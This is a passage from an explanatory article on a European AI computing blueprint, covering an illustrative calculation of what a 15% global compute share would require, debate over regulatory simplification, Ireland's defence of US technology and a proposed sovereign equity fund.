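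The boldest figure in the blueprint is a target for Europe to have 15% of global computing capacity. It is a moving target, because other countries are building too. Suppose Europe had 5% today and the world's capacity doubled every year until 2030. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem. If the world has 100 units now, Europe has 5. After four years the world would have 1,600, and Europe would need:

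1,600 × 0.15 = 240 units

240 ÷ 5 = 48 times its current capacity

On these assumptions, seven gigafactories that together slightly more than doubled Europe's capacity would be far from enough. The real multiple could be much lower or higher, but Europe would need to expand its capacity faster than the rest of the world for several years, and its largest project has not started.

#### Who might object?

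Snabe said faster progress depends on simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing. Certification could help small buyers most, because a factory with 50 employees would not have to repeat checks that a trusted body had already done.

Simplification is more controversial. Carolan reported that critics of the Digital Omnibus already think it favours business and weakens human rights protections, and they would probably object to further cuts for the same reason. Some cuts would be harmless, such as removing a form that companies have to send to two authorities, but removing a check on whether software discriminates against job applicants could hurt people.

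Ireland's government was defending American technology as the blueprint came out, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026). This fits the government's view that Europe can develop its own suppliers without turning foreign ones away. The headline overstates the plan's progress, since the Commission had only received recommendations, promised to review them and opened an online survey for comments.

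A week earlier, the Commission had included the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund in its proposed Quantum Act to help close Europe's investment gap in critical technologies. An equity fund buys shares in companies, so the public can share in their profits and losses. It is unclear whether this is the financing proposal that von der Leyen had promised the leaders in Dublin. Unlike Snabe's blueprint, the fund is part of a draft law, so the Parliament and the Council will have to decide on it.
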